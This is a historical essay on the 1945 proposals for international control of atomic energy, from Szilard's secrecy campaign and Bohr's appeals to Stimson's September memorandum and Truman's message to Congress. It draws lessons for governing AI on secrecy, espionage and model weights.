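# The Atomic Precedent for Governing AI, from Truman's 1945 Message to Today's Proposals

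## The bomb and the idea of international control

In the 1940s, "international control of atomic energy" meant using a treaty or an international body to govern atomic weapons, the materials in them and the plants that make those materials. "Atomic energy" then meant the energy that atomic nuclei release when they split, whether in a bomb or in a power station. Scientists close to the wartime bomb project raised the idea of international control before the public knew the project existed, and governments took it up after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. In October, President Harry Truman told Congress that the new force was "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas" (Truman Library, 1945). The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan in 1946 but could not agree on either. Researchers and executives concerned with artificial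 intelligence (AI) now study the episode as a precedent.

### Fission and fissile material

When a free neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the US government's public account of the bomb project in 1945, described four possible fates for a neutron in the chapter *Statement Of The Problem*. It can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by an impurity, be absorbed by uranium without splitting it, or cause another fission. The chain reaction continues if the surplus of neutrons from fission exceeds the losses from the other three processes. A larger sphere of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons because they escape through the surface, which grows with the square of the radius, while fission takes place throughout the volume, which grows with the cube. Below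 a critical size, too many neutrons escape for the reaction to continue.

Natural uranium will not explode, because only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form, or isotope, that tends to absorb neutrons. A bomb needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1940, guesses of the amount needed ranged from one to a hundred kilograms of uranium-235, which would have to be extracted from at least 140 times as much natural uranium. A kilogram that split completely would release as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT.

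The Manhattan Project, the American programme in which Britain and Canada were partners, took two routes to this material. One was to enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235 in it. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using their small difference in mass. In 1940, hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, described the methods in use at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945). One plant pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous membranes, which let the lighter atoms through slightly more readily. Another held a liquid uranium compound between a hot and a cold surface, so that the lighter part gathered at the top. The third, the electromagnetic plant, sent charged uranium atoms through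 a magnetic field, where the lighter ones followed a tighter curve into a separate receiver. By April 1945 the project was beginning to combine the three methods, with the first two plants feeding partly enriched material to the electromagnetic plant for the last step.

The other route to a bomb used plutonium, which Groves described as not found in nature. At Hanford, Washington, operators loaded uranium cylinders into a large block of graphite, then called a pile and now a reactor. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made a chain reaction possible even in natural uranium. Some neutrons split uranium-235 and kept the reaction going, while uranium-238 captured others and turned into plutonium through two radioactive decays. After about three months, the operators removed the cylinders and extracted the plutonium chemically, which was not possible in the enrichment route.

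Most of the effort went into these plants. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. The table lists the Brookings figures for the three main sites alongside the staff numbers Groves gave in April 1945, when construction at Hanford was essentially over.

| Site | Work | Cost to the end of 1945 | People employed, April 1945 |
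|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | about 79,000 |
| Hanford | Producing plutonium | $390 million | about 6,500 |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and making the bombs | $74 million | about 6,100 |

The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that about 80 per cent of the project's money went to producing fissile material and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that dominates popular accounts. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, but turnover was high, so many more people took part. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), Wellerstein estimates the total by August 1945 at about half a million, or one American in 250. This is a rough figure that assumes a replacement rate of 17 per cent a month.

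Germany is a partial test of the claim that industrial production was a bigger obstacle to the bomb than physics. German scientists were wrong on some points and behind on others, but in Wellerstein's judgement their understanding was not too far off. However, they never came close to a programme of industrial production. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, made much the same point when he told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

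### Theory, know-how and materials

Politicians and journalists in 1945 argued over whether to share "the secret" of the bomb. They used the phrase indiscriminately for scientific theory (the physics of fission and chain reactions), manufacturing know-how (the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering of the plants) and materials (uranium ore, and the fissile material the plants made from it). A government can keep some of these to itself much more easily than others.

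In his closing chapter, *General Summary*, Smyth wrote that physicists around the world already knew many of the principles in 1940. Wellerstein argues that Smyth's account focused on physics largely because the physics was the least secret part of the work. It left out the metallurgy and the design of the production plants.

Truman distinguished theory from know-how at a press conference on 8 October 1945 (Truman Library, 1945). He told reporters that scientists everywhere had the knowledge and that only the know-how was "our secret", which he compared to knowing how to build a B-29 bomber or mass-produce cars. He then said that handing over the know-how would do other countries little good, since they lacked the industrial plant to use it. Near the end, a reporter asked whether resources were a difficulty too. Truman answered that the difficulty was principally resources and industrial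 plant, so the main obstacle he described was no longer know-how.

Truman considered engineering know-how to be the secret itself, but Time's *Heads Up*, an article on the same controversy, lists it among the advantages that the United States would still hold after the secret of manufacture had got out. There was confusion in the Cabinet too. According to notes at the Truman Library, Truman told his colleagues that the proposal before them was to exchange scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge, but Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, still thought that the country should keep the secret of the bomb. A memorandum of the time in the State Department files points out that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, who had made the proposal, had not recommended telling the Soviet Union or anyone else how to produce the weapon.

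Know-how could stay secret for a while, but probably not forever. Smyth thought several processes the project had passed over could also have been made to work, so another country did not need the American blueprints. Stimson (1945), in *Memo of Discussion with Truman*, had already expected in April that scientists would find much easier and cheaper methods, and that smaller nations might eventually build a bomb.

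Ore looked easier to control. Groves knew of only three moderately substantial sources, in the Belgian Congo, northern Canada and the Colorado plateau, with the Congo far ahead of the others. In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust with $25 million to buy such ores abroad, and in September they reached an agreement with Belgium over the Congo's supply. But *Statement Of The Problem* puts uranium at about four parts per million of the earth's crust and notes that nobody had yet established how much many known deposits held. The Anglo-American hold on ore therefore depended partly on how little exploration had been done. A country could get fissile material, by contrast, only by building plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford.

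### Power and bombs from the same plants

A power station and a bomb use the chain reaction differently, but they share a supply line. Smyth explained that steady power generally requires slow neutrons in a mixture of uranium and a material such as graphite, while a bomb requires fast neutrons in uranium-235 or plutonium. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes plutonium, whatever its owner's purpose. Designers were also considering reactors that used uranium with a little extra uranium-235, and a plant that enriches uranium slightly for them does the early part of the work of enriching it for a bomb.

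In a joint declaration of 15 November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, acknowledged that military use of atomic energy depends "in large part, upon the same methods and processes" as industrial use (Truman Library, 1945). In the Truman Library's text, this point helps explain why the three governments would withhold detailed industrial information until effective safeguards existed. The British text in Hansard (1945), the record of Parliament, also gives it as a reason why no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee that an aggressive country would not make bombs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Nonproliferation Turns 60* (2005) takes the shared methods to mean that any barrier between civil and military use has to consist of political bargains, because secrecy cannot separate the two.

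Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of the period for the Centre for the Governance of AI, find that advocates of international control ruled out a ban on the whole technology, which would have removed the problem, because the world would lose the benefits. Those benefits were still a hope in 1945. In his statement on the day of Hiroshima, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted in 2006 as *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”*, Truman admitted that atomic power could not yet compete commercially with coal, oil or hydropower. A committee that Groves had appointed in 1944 agreed that a great industry might arise, perhaps comparable with electronics, but expected it to grow slowly over many years. Smyth, who sat on the committee, saw a good chance of nuclear power for special purposes within ten years, and of radioactive materials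 for research and perhaps medicine in about the same time. An early estimate was that the known uranium deposits could meet all American power needs for 200 years, but Smyth called it probably optimistic.

A total ban would have meant giving up almost nothing in 1945 but an unknown amount later. A ban on bombs alone would have left every owner of a large plant close to having a bomb. Proposals for international control were attempts to find something between the two.

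### The United Nations in autumn 1945

The United Nations was the obvious home for such a scheme, but it barely existed. Delegates from fifty countries had signed its charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first test explosion in New Mexico. The charter provides in general terms for plans to regulate armaments but does not mention atomic energy, which was still a military secret when it was signed. It came into force on 24 October. Three weeks earlier, in his message to Congress, Truman had warned that talks on the bomb could not safely wait until the organisation was functioning.

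The charter gave every member state a vote in the General Assembly, which could debate and recommend, but only the Security Council could compel states to act. The council had eleven members, five of them permanent: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. It could order economic sanctions or military action, and its decisions bound all member states. However, any decision on more than procedure needed seven votes, and any permanent member could veto it by voting against it. The council therefore could take no enforcement action against any of the five, or against a country that one of them chose to shield.

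The November declaration called for a commission under the United Nations to work out proposals for control. The General Assembly created it in January 1946 as the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

### AI models, chips and weights

The AI systems that prompt comparison with the bomb are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it large amounts of text, images or other data, measures how far its output falls from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an immense number of times. Training frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, takes many thousands of specialised chips in data centres weeks or months. Compute is the processing that these chips do, counted in arithmetic operations.

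Training produces a file of model weights. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them. Private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead the work, and governments have so far acted on it largely from outside. For example, the US Department of Commerce has used export controls on the hardware for training frontier models to preserve an American lead, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND.

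Interest in 1945 comes partly from current proposals for governing AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Vermeer chose nuclear technology as one of four cases, alongside the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chiefly because influential people were borrowing from those models of governance. Zaidi and Dafoe were drawn to 1945 as a rare case in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people inside the state that held the monopoly considered giving it up. They list many differences between AI and the bomb, and caution that this is a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore put less weight on the outcome than on how the people involved formed their beliefs and chose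 their strategies.

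## Warnings before Hiroshima, 1939–1945

People in and around the bomb project had been asking for new institutions for years before Truman asked Congress for them in October 1945. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, tried to stop his colleagues from publishing their findings on fission. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was built. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, drafted a plan for an international body that September, and a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck made a last appeal for international control in June 1945.

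### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, soon after he fled to England from the Nazis and five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs what Szilard did next from letters and interviews. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he wrote to Frederick Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for money and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

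The discovery of fission in December 1938 made a chain reaction much more plausible. Szilard, by then in New York, raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but to Fermi this meant playing down a remote possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

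Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris was also studying this, and on 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to warn him that a cable asking for silence might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia group had meanwhile found about two per fission, which made a chain reaction look just possible. German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the group was finishing its papers. Fermi still disliked secrecy but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the papers back.

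Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a full scheme to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, or that physicists could hide important results from military experts, but he went along.

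Joliot refused to withhold his team's results. He believed in open science, and his team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees loosely connected to Columbia were promoting it. They also needed to publish first to win funding for work on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken American press release had convinced them that the main result was already public. On 22 April *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and Weart thinks the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

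Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one that unintentionally described the easiest route to a bomb, through plutonium. The head of the Columbia group also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists later got this measurement wrong, abandoned graphite and depended on heavy water, a rare substance they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives a reason for doubt: Soviet physicists published an accurate value for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice.

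In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of Turner's route. Colleagues protested from as far away as Britain. As a member of a National Research Council committee, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. He told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually with its original date. Within a few weeks physicists had a working system of censorship without a government order. After plutonium was discovered that December, its details stayed out of print until the end of the war, according to Inference.

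Breit's plan protected authors' priority much as Szilard's had, but it needed only the consent of American editors, while Szilard's had needed the consent of rival laboratories in several countries. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

### Bohr's case for telling the Soviet Union

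Once the government took over the work, secrecy covered policy as well as physics. In October 1941 Bush and Roosevelt discussed postwar control, but according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* there was no follow-up. Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of top officials, and Bush told the project's scientists to stay out of it. Ord considers excluding them a large mistake, because they had thought about the consequences for longer than the politicians.

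Bohr was an exception because he was famous and had arrived late. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American project only when he reached England. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he had friends among Soviet physicists and was sure that the wartime alliance would not outlast the war. He also expected that another country could do the huge work of 1943 much more easily ten or twenty years later. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says he knew the Soviets had been aware of the project since 1942.

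Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Ord writes that Roosevelt sent Bohr to Churchill after hearing the plan, but Zaidi and Dafoe's dates put the Churchill meeting first. Bohr wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt, dated 3 July, and later published its political passages and parts of a March 1945 supplement in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr 1950).

Bohr argued that the American lead would not last, because the project had turned out smaller than expected and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the material for the bomb. Without an agreement, he wrote, "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace" to security. He thought customary controls could not prevent an arms race because a country could prepare in secret. Governments would have to open their industry and military preparations to each other, and none would do so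 without a guarantee that the others were doing the same.

That required trust, and Bohr thought 1944 was the best time to build it because the Allies still had a common enemy and no one yet had a bomb. An offer from the side in the lead would show good faith, since that side had something to give up. Once the bomb was finished, the same offer could look like a threat. In the supplement, he warned that delay might give the approach "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. He also thought governments could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what each would concede.

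In the preliminary talks Bohr proposed, governments needed only to ask each other how they would respond if physics produced something that called for exceptional measures. Scientists who knew each other from before the war could make the first contact without committing anyone. Ord describes the plan as sharing the weapon with the Soviets, but in the passages he published, Bohr proposed only early consultation, and an exchange of information as part of an agreement on control.

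Bohr's proposal was weak on what would follow the first conversation. In July 1944 he acknowledged that control would involve "intricate technical and administrative problems" but did not discuss them further. The supplement partly filled the gap. It proposed opening every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to international supervision, with a standing committee of experts to revise the controls as technology changed. Bohr believed that the unusual plants needed for fissile material would make supervision easier. However, he did not explain in what order countries would open their plants, what the United States would hand over at each stage, or what would happen if a country turned inspectors away halfway through. These gaps mattered to the American president, whose country was ahead and would have to give up much at the start while depending on Stalin for the benefit. Bohr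 expected that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once governments had considered the alternative.

Churchill rejected the idea outright. Roosevelt was encouraging in August, but in September he and Churchill signed a secret note of their agreement at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State. In the note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they refused to tell the world about the project, known in Britain by the code name "Tube Alloys", with a view to international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, a clause missing from the State Department's published copy. Bush and Groves discussed the matter a few days later and saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work, according to a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) of 23 September.

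Ord judges with hindsight that Bohr's plan risked little, since Soviet spies already had access to the secrets. He leaves open whether it would have prevented the Cold War, or even whether it was a good idea given what was known in 1944. The spying also weakens the case for the plan, because Stalin would have learned little from being told, and any benefit would have had to come from the gesture of telling him. But silence had a drawback that Churchill and Roosevelt did not take into account. By February 1945 Soviet intelligence had reported that the Americans and British were buying up the world's uranium, which was evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were working against it.

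### The Bush–Conant memorandum

Bush learned of the talks with Churchill at a White House meeting on 22 September. He recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Roosevelt apparently claimed not to know why Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had been in touch with Bohr, was worried about the bomb after the war. In another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush reported telling Stimson, the Secretary of War, three days after the meeting that he was "much disturbed", because Roosevelt seemed to have settled post-war relations with Britain on the project without consulting the Americans who had studied it. The only technical adviser at the talks had been Churchill's adviser, Lord Cherwell. Szilard's 1935 letter had been addressed to him under his earlier name, Frederick Lindemann.

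Bush suspected that Roosevelt wanted Britain and the United States to keep the bomb to themselves and police the world with it. He feared that this would drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts of their own and eventually lead to a catastrophic war. At Stimson's urging, Bush and Conant wrote an alternative at the end of September. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. To prevent a race, they proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, which would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, industrial plants and military facilities in every country. Bohr had relied on trust, rather than inspection, to make openness possible.

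Their forecast was fairly good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, nearly five years after the memorandum. According to Ord, spying is often estimated to have saved the Soviets one or two years, so without it the interval might have been six or seven years. Groves had expected them to take twenty.

The Department of Energy history records that neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt. It was raised again in May 1945, after Roosevelt's death, when Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. Stimson had already warned Truman in April that it would be unrealistic to plan a world peace organisation without taking account of the weapon. Bush and Conant still wanted free exchange under international control. Groves thought the bomb would give the United States a lasting advantage, and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary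 of State, wanted to press ahead and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable.

The committee tentatively agreed with Byrnes that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with the Soviet Union. On 6 June Stimson described a control plan to Truman that kept much of what Bush and Conant had proposed. All countries would make their atomic work public, and an international committee would have complete power to inspect. But the United States would disclose no secrets until the controls were in place, whereas Bohr had wanted an early approach to build the confidence that control would require.

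### The Franck Report

Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee of seven scientists, including Szilard, at the project's Chicago laboratory. They finished their report on 11 June 1945 and addressed it to Stimson. The report argued that the United States could not prevent a nuclear arms race by hiding the science or monopolizing uranium, because Soviet scientists knew enough to catch up within a few years. It held that only an international agreement could offer protection, and that how the United States first used the bomb would affect the chances of reaching one. A surprise attack on Japan would make it hard for other countries to trust an American promise to give up such weapons. The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

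The committee also sketched how control might work, a practical question that Bohr's July memorandum had left open. Governments could ration uranium ore, or allow unlimited mining and keep exact accounts of what happened to every pound.

Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. That month the Interim Committee asked its scientific panel (Lawrence, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton) whether a non-lethal demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. Ord reports that the four considered many suggestions and reluctantly concluded that none would work. The panel's question was narrower than the one Franck's committee had raised, since a demonstration that failed to end the war might still have helped later negotiations. In July Szilard tried once more with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which nearly seventy colleagues signed. It went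 through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

One part of Bohr's advice got further. Oppenheimer and other scientists persuaded the Interim Committee to recommend telling the Soviets about the bomb before its use, and perhaps proposing talks on making it an aid to peace. But Stimson was losing confidence, and at the Potsdam Conference in July he wrote to Truman that no control organisation could work if it had to rely on a police state, a view he revised in September. On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusually destructive force, but did not mention talks. Stalin, who knew about the bomb from his spies, said he was glad to hear it.

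### What writers on AI conclude about secrecy

Szilard and the spies are now standard examples in the debate over whether AI developers should keep dangerous work secret. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they disagree about secrecy.

The researcher Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. Hatz reads her as finding "at best limited or ambiguous success". MIRI's own summary, *New report* (2015), is more favourable. It credits Szilard with keeping many sensitive results out of print and with probably slowing the German project, though it adds that this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for other reasons. The two accounts are compatible, since Szilard was fairly good at getting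 papers withheld after 1939, but it is hard to show that withholding them changed the outcome. But he also helped to start the American programme, by getting Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt in August 1939.

Soviet spies obtained about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb, by one Soviet estimate, and in September 1941 they passed on a summary of a secret British report only two months after it was written. Ord infers from this that even an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. He is arguing against the suggestion that developers should build more powerful AI first and work out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. That plan requires a lead long enough to allow a pause. If rivals are close behind, there is almost no time to spend on safety, so safety research has to happen alongside development.

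The main objection, which Ord raises himself, is that only the Soviets spied this successfully, and they had unusual advantages, including many Western sympathisers who refused payment. He still guesses that spying will remain effective, and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did. His dates also fit his range only loosely. American physicists worked out in May 1940 that plutonium should make a bomb, but the Soviets learned this in March 1943, almost three years later. The Soviets had detailed documents on the plutonium bomb by October 1945, but needed almost four more years to build one, largely because they had to find uranium and build the plants. A rival that steals an AI company's research ideas would likewise still need chips to use them, though one that steals model weights gets the finished product.

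Some recent proposals reflect this difference. Hatz describes a strategy, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, that includes securing model weights and advanced chips. Neither Grace in 2015 nor Ord in 2022 studied security at AI companies. Their evidence concerns whether scientists can keep ideas to themselves, so it has less bearing on whether a company can guard a file.

Secrecy can also do harm when it works. Soviet scientists realized that the Americans must be working on a bomb when well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. After the war, Soviet readers compared two editions of Smyth's official account, found that a sentence on a reactor problem had been removed, and realized that the problem was important. Zaidi and Dafoe worry more about the damage to decision-making at home, as with the Hyde Park agreement. Roosevelt did not show it to any of his advisers,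 so Bush and Conant were planning for international control without knowing that the president had signed a paper refusing it. Truman inherited the agreement without knowing it existed, and before Potsdam Stimson had to ask the British for a copy.

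## Truman's message of October 1945

On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress for a law to control atomic energy in the United States and announced that he would open talks on controlling it abroad. Much of his language came from Stimson, who had spent his last weeks as Secretary of War urging him to make a direct offer to the Soviet Union. Truman repeated Stimson's reasons for an offer but did not make one. He talked to Britain and Canada first, and the three governments then passed the question to the United Nations, which in January 1946 created a commission to study it.

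### Stimson's proposal

In September 1945 Stimson and Byrnes, now Secretary of State, disagreed about how to use the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Byrnes was leaving for a conference of foreign ministers in London and still expected the bomb to make the Soviets easier to deal with. Stimson noted in his diary that Byrnes wanted "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket" at the conference, according to a history from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. While Byrnes was away, Stimson took a different plan to Truman.

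Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, began by writing that many people saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet influence in Europe. He was certain that the Soviet government had noticed. Britain was already a partner in the project, so if the Soviets stayed outside it, they would face an "Anglo-Saxon bloc" that had the bomb, and would almost certainly start a secret race to build their own. He thought there was evidence that they might already have begun.

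Stimson estimated that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb. They tested one in August 1949, about two weeks before his minimum. He thought the exact time mattered much less than whether they would be cooperative partners once they succeeded. He admitted that approaching them early meant "gambling on their good faith" and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But he saw a greater risk in negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because suspicion would make the Soviets work harder on a bomb and make a lasting agreement less likely.

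Stimson had changed his mind since July, when his paper for the Potsdam Conference, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, dwelt on the Soviet police state. In the letter that accompanied his September memorandum, he told Truman that he still wanted the Soviet system to change but no longer believed that the bomb could force it to. He thought the Soviets would resent any demand for internal reform as a condition of sharing, and that a closer relationship over atomic energy might bring reform sooner.

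Stimson proposed that the United States, after talking to the British, offer to stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. It would impound the bombs it already had if the three governments agreed not to use one in war unless all three consented. They might also share the commercial and humanitarian benefits of later discoveries. France and China could join afterwards, and the agreement could eventually become part of the United Nations system. Stimson considered it most important that the offer come directly from the United States, because he expected the Soviets to ignore a proposal from a large conference in which many small countries had a say.

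Stimson did not explain how the United States would find out whether the Soviets had stopped. In June he had wanted an international committee with complete power to inspect, but the September memorandum did not propose any inspection. This omission mattered because only American compliance would have been visible. Everyone could have seen whether the United States had locked up its bombs and converted or closed its large plants, but the Soviet Union had no bombs to lock up and its laboratories were secret, so nobody could have checked whether it was keeping its promise.

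### The Cabinet debate

Truman told Stimson he agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence" and had him present the plan to the Cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. Stimson sent the memorandum ahead to Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, who was standing in for Byrnes. Stimson had reason to expect Acheson's support. According to the essay *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), the news of Hiroshima had horrified Acheson, who wrote that without some organisation of the great powers "we shall be gone geese for fair."

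The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) record each speaker in a line or two. Stimson said they had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away", and that the problem was how to handle it safely in the meantime. Acheson agreed and saw no alternative. Fred Vinson, the Secretary of the Treasury, replied that if they gave this away, then to be consistent they should also give away information on every other war gadget. He feared that the United States would hand over everything and receive nothing, and recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy and then slept until Japan attacked. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted to keep carrying a big stick.

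Abe Fortas, who spoke for the Department of the Interior, argued against protecting the secret on practical grounds. He said that secrecy would hold back the industrial use of atomic energy, and that the secret of the bomb would not last long anyway once industry was using the principles. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, said that nobody could restrain science.

OSTI describes the Cabinet as unenthusiastic, but the notes suggest a more divided meeting. Six speakers agreed with Stimson outright, including Acheson and Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him at the War Department. Three opposed him, including Vinson. Julius Krug, the head of the War Production Board, agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months for tempers to cool, and two others sided with Krug. The notes give several reasons for Vinson's position but none for most of Stimson's supporters. It was a larger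 difficulty for Stimson that the discussion drifted, as OSTI points out, from his proposal to approach Moscow to whether the United States should share information about the bomb.

Newspapers added to the confusion. The next day the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* relayed a *New York Times* report that the Cabinet, after its longest session under Truman, had failed to decide on a proposal by Wallace to reveal the secret to Russia. This misrepresented Stimson's offer of a mutual halt as Wallace's plan to give the bomb away. The report added that the Army and Navy wanted to tell nobody until someone had discovered "an antidote". In polls at the end of September, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the members of Congress questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets with other countries. Stimson had not proposed such sharing, but Truman still had to deal with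 a Congress that opposed it.

Truman asked those present to send him their opinions in writing. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson and gave clearer reasons than anyone had at the meeting. The scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the project had no doubt that the Soviet Union could build a bomb without American help within four to twenty years. Scientists had also warned that a war fought with improved bombs might end civilization. Patterson concluded that the United States should try to prevent an arms race even though it would probably lead it for some time. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, disagreed. He regarded the bomb as "the property of the American people", which the government should not give away without their approval.

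### Acheson's memorandum and the source of Truman's words

Acheson sent Truman his own memorandum on 25 September. The archive record *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023) summarises it. He called continued secrecy futile and dangerous, since the theory was already widely known and no country could protect itself once others had the bomb. He worried that the Soviet Union would see the joint work with Britain and Canada as a combination against it, and thought a policy of exclusion would make an organised peace impossible.

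Acheson's programme was more gradual than Stimson's. The two sides would exchange scientific information, begin to work together on atomic power, and renounce further development of the bomb, with enough inspection for each to have confidence in the other. The first approach to Moscow would disclose nothing substantial beyond what the United States had already published. Acheson also considered the audience at home, which Stimson had hardly mentioned. He advised the president to send Congress a message explaining why cooperation was necessary, report on the talks later, and seek any legislation the agreements required.

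Truman sent such a message eight days afterwards, and several of its best-known phrases are close to phrases in Stimson's memorandum.

| Stimson, 11 September | Truman, 3 October |
|---|---|
| "too revolutionary and dangerous to fit into the old concepts" | "too revolutionary to consider in the framework of old ideas"; also "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts" |
| "await the slow progress of time" | "rely on the slow progress of time" |
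| "civilization demands that some day we shall arrive at a satisfactory international arrangement" | "Civilization demands that we shall reach at the earliest possible date a satisfactory arrangement" |
| "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" | "a desperate armament race" |

As the first row shows, Stimson's phrase about human control over "the forces of nature" became two phrases in the message. The message cites the dangerous forces of nature to justify strict control within the United States, and the revolutionary new force to justify talks with other countries. The premise that foreign scientists already knew the theory more likely came from Acheson's memorandum, because Stimson did not use that premise on 11 September.

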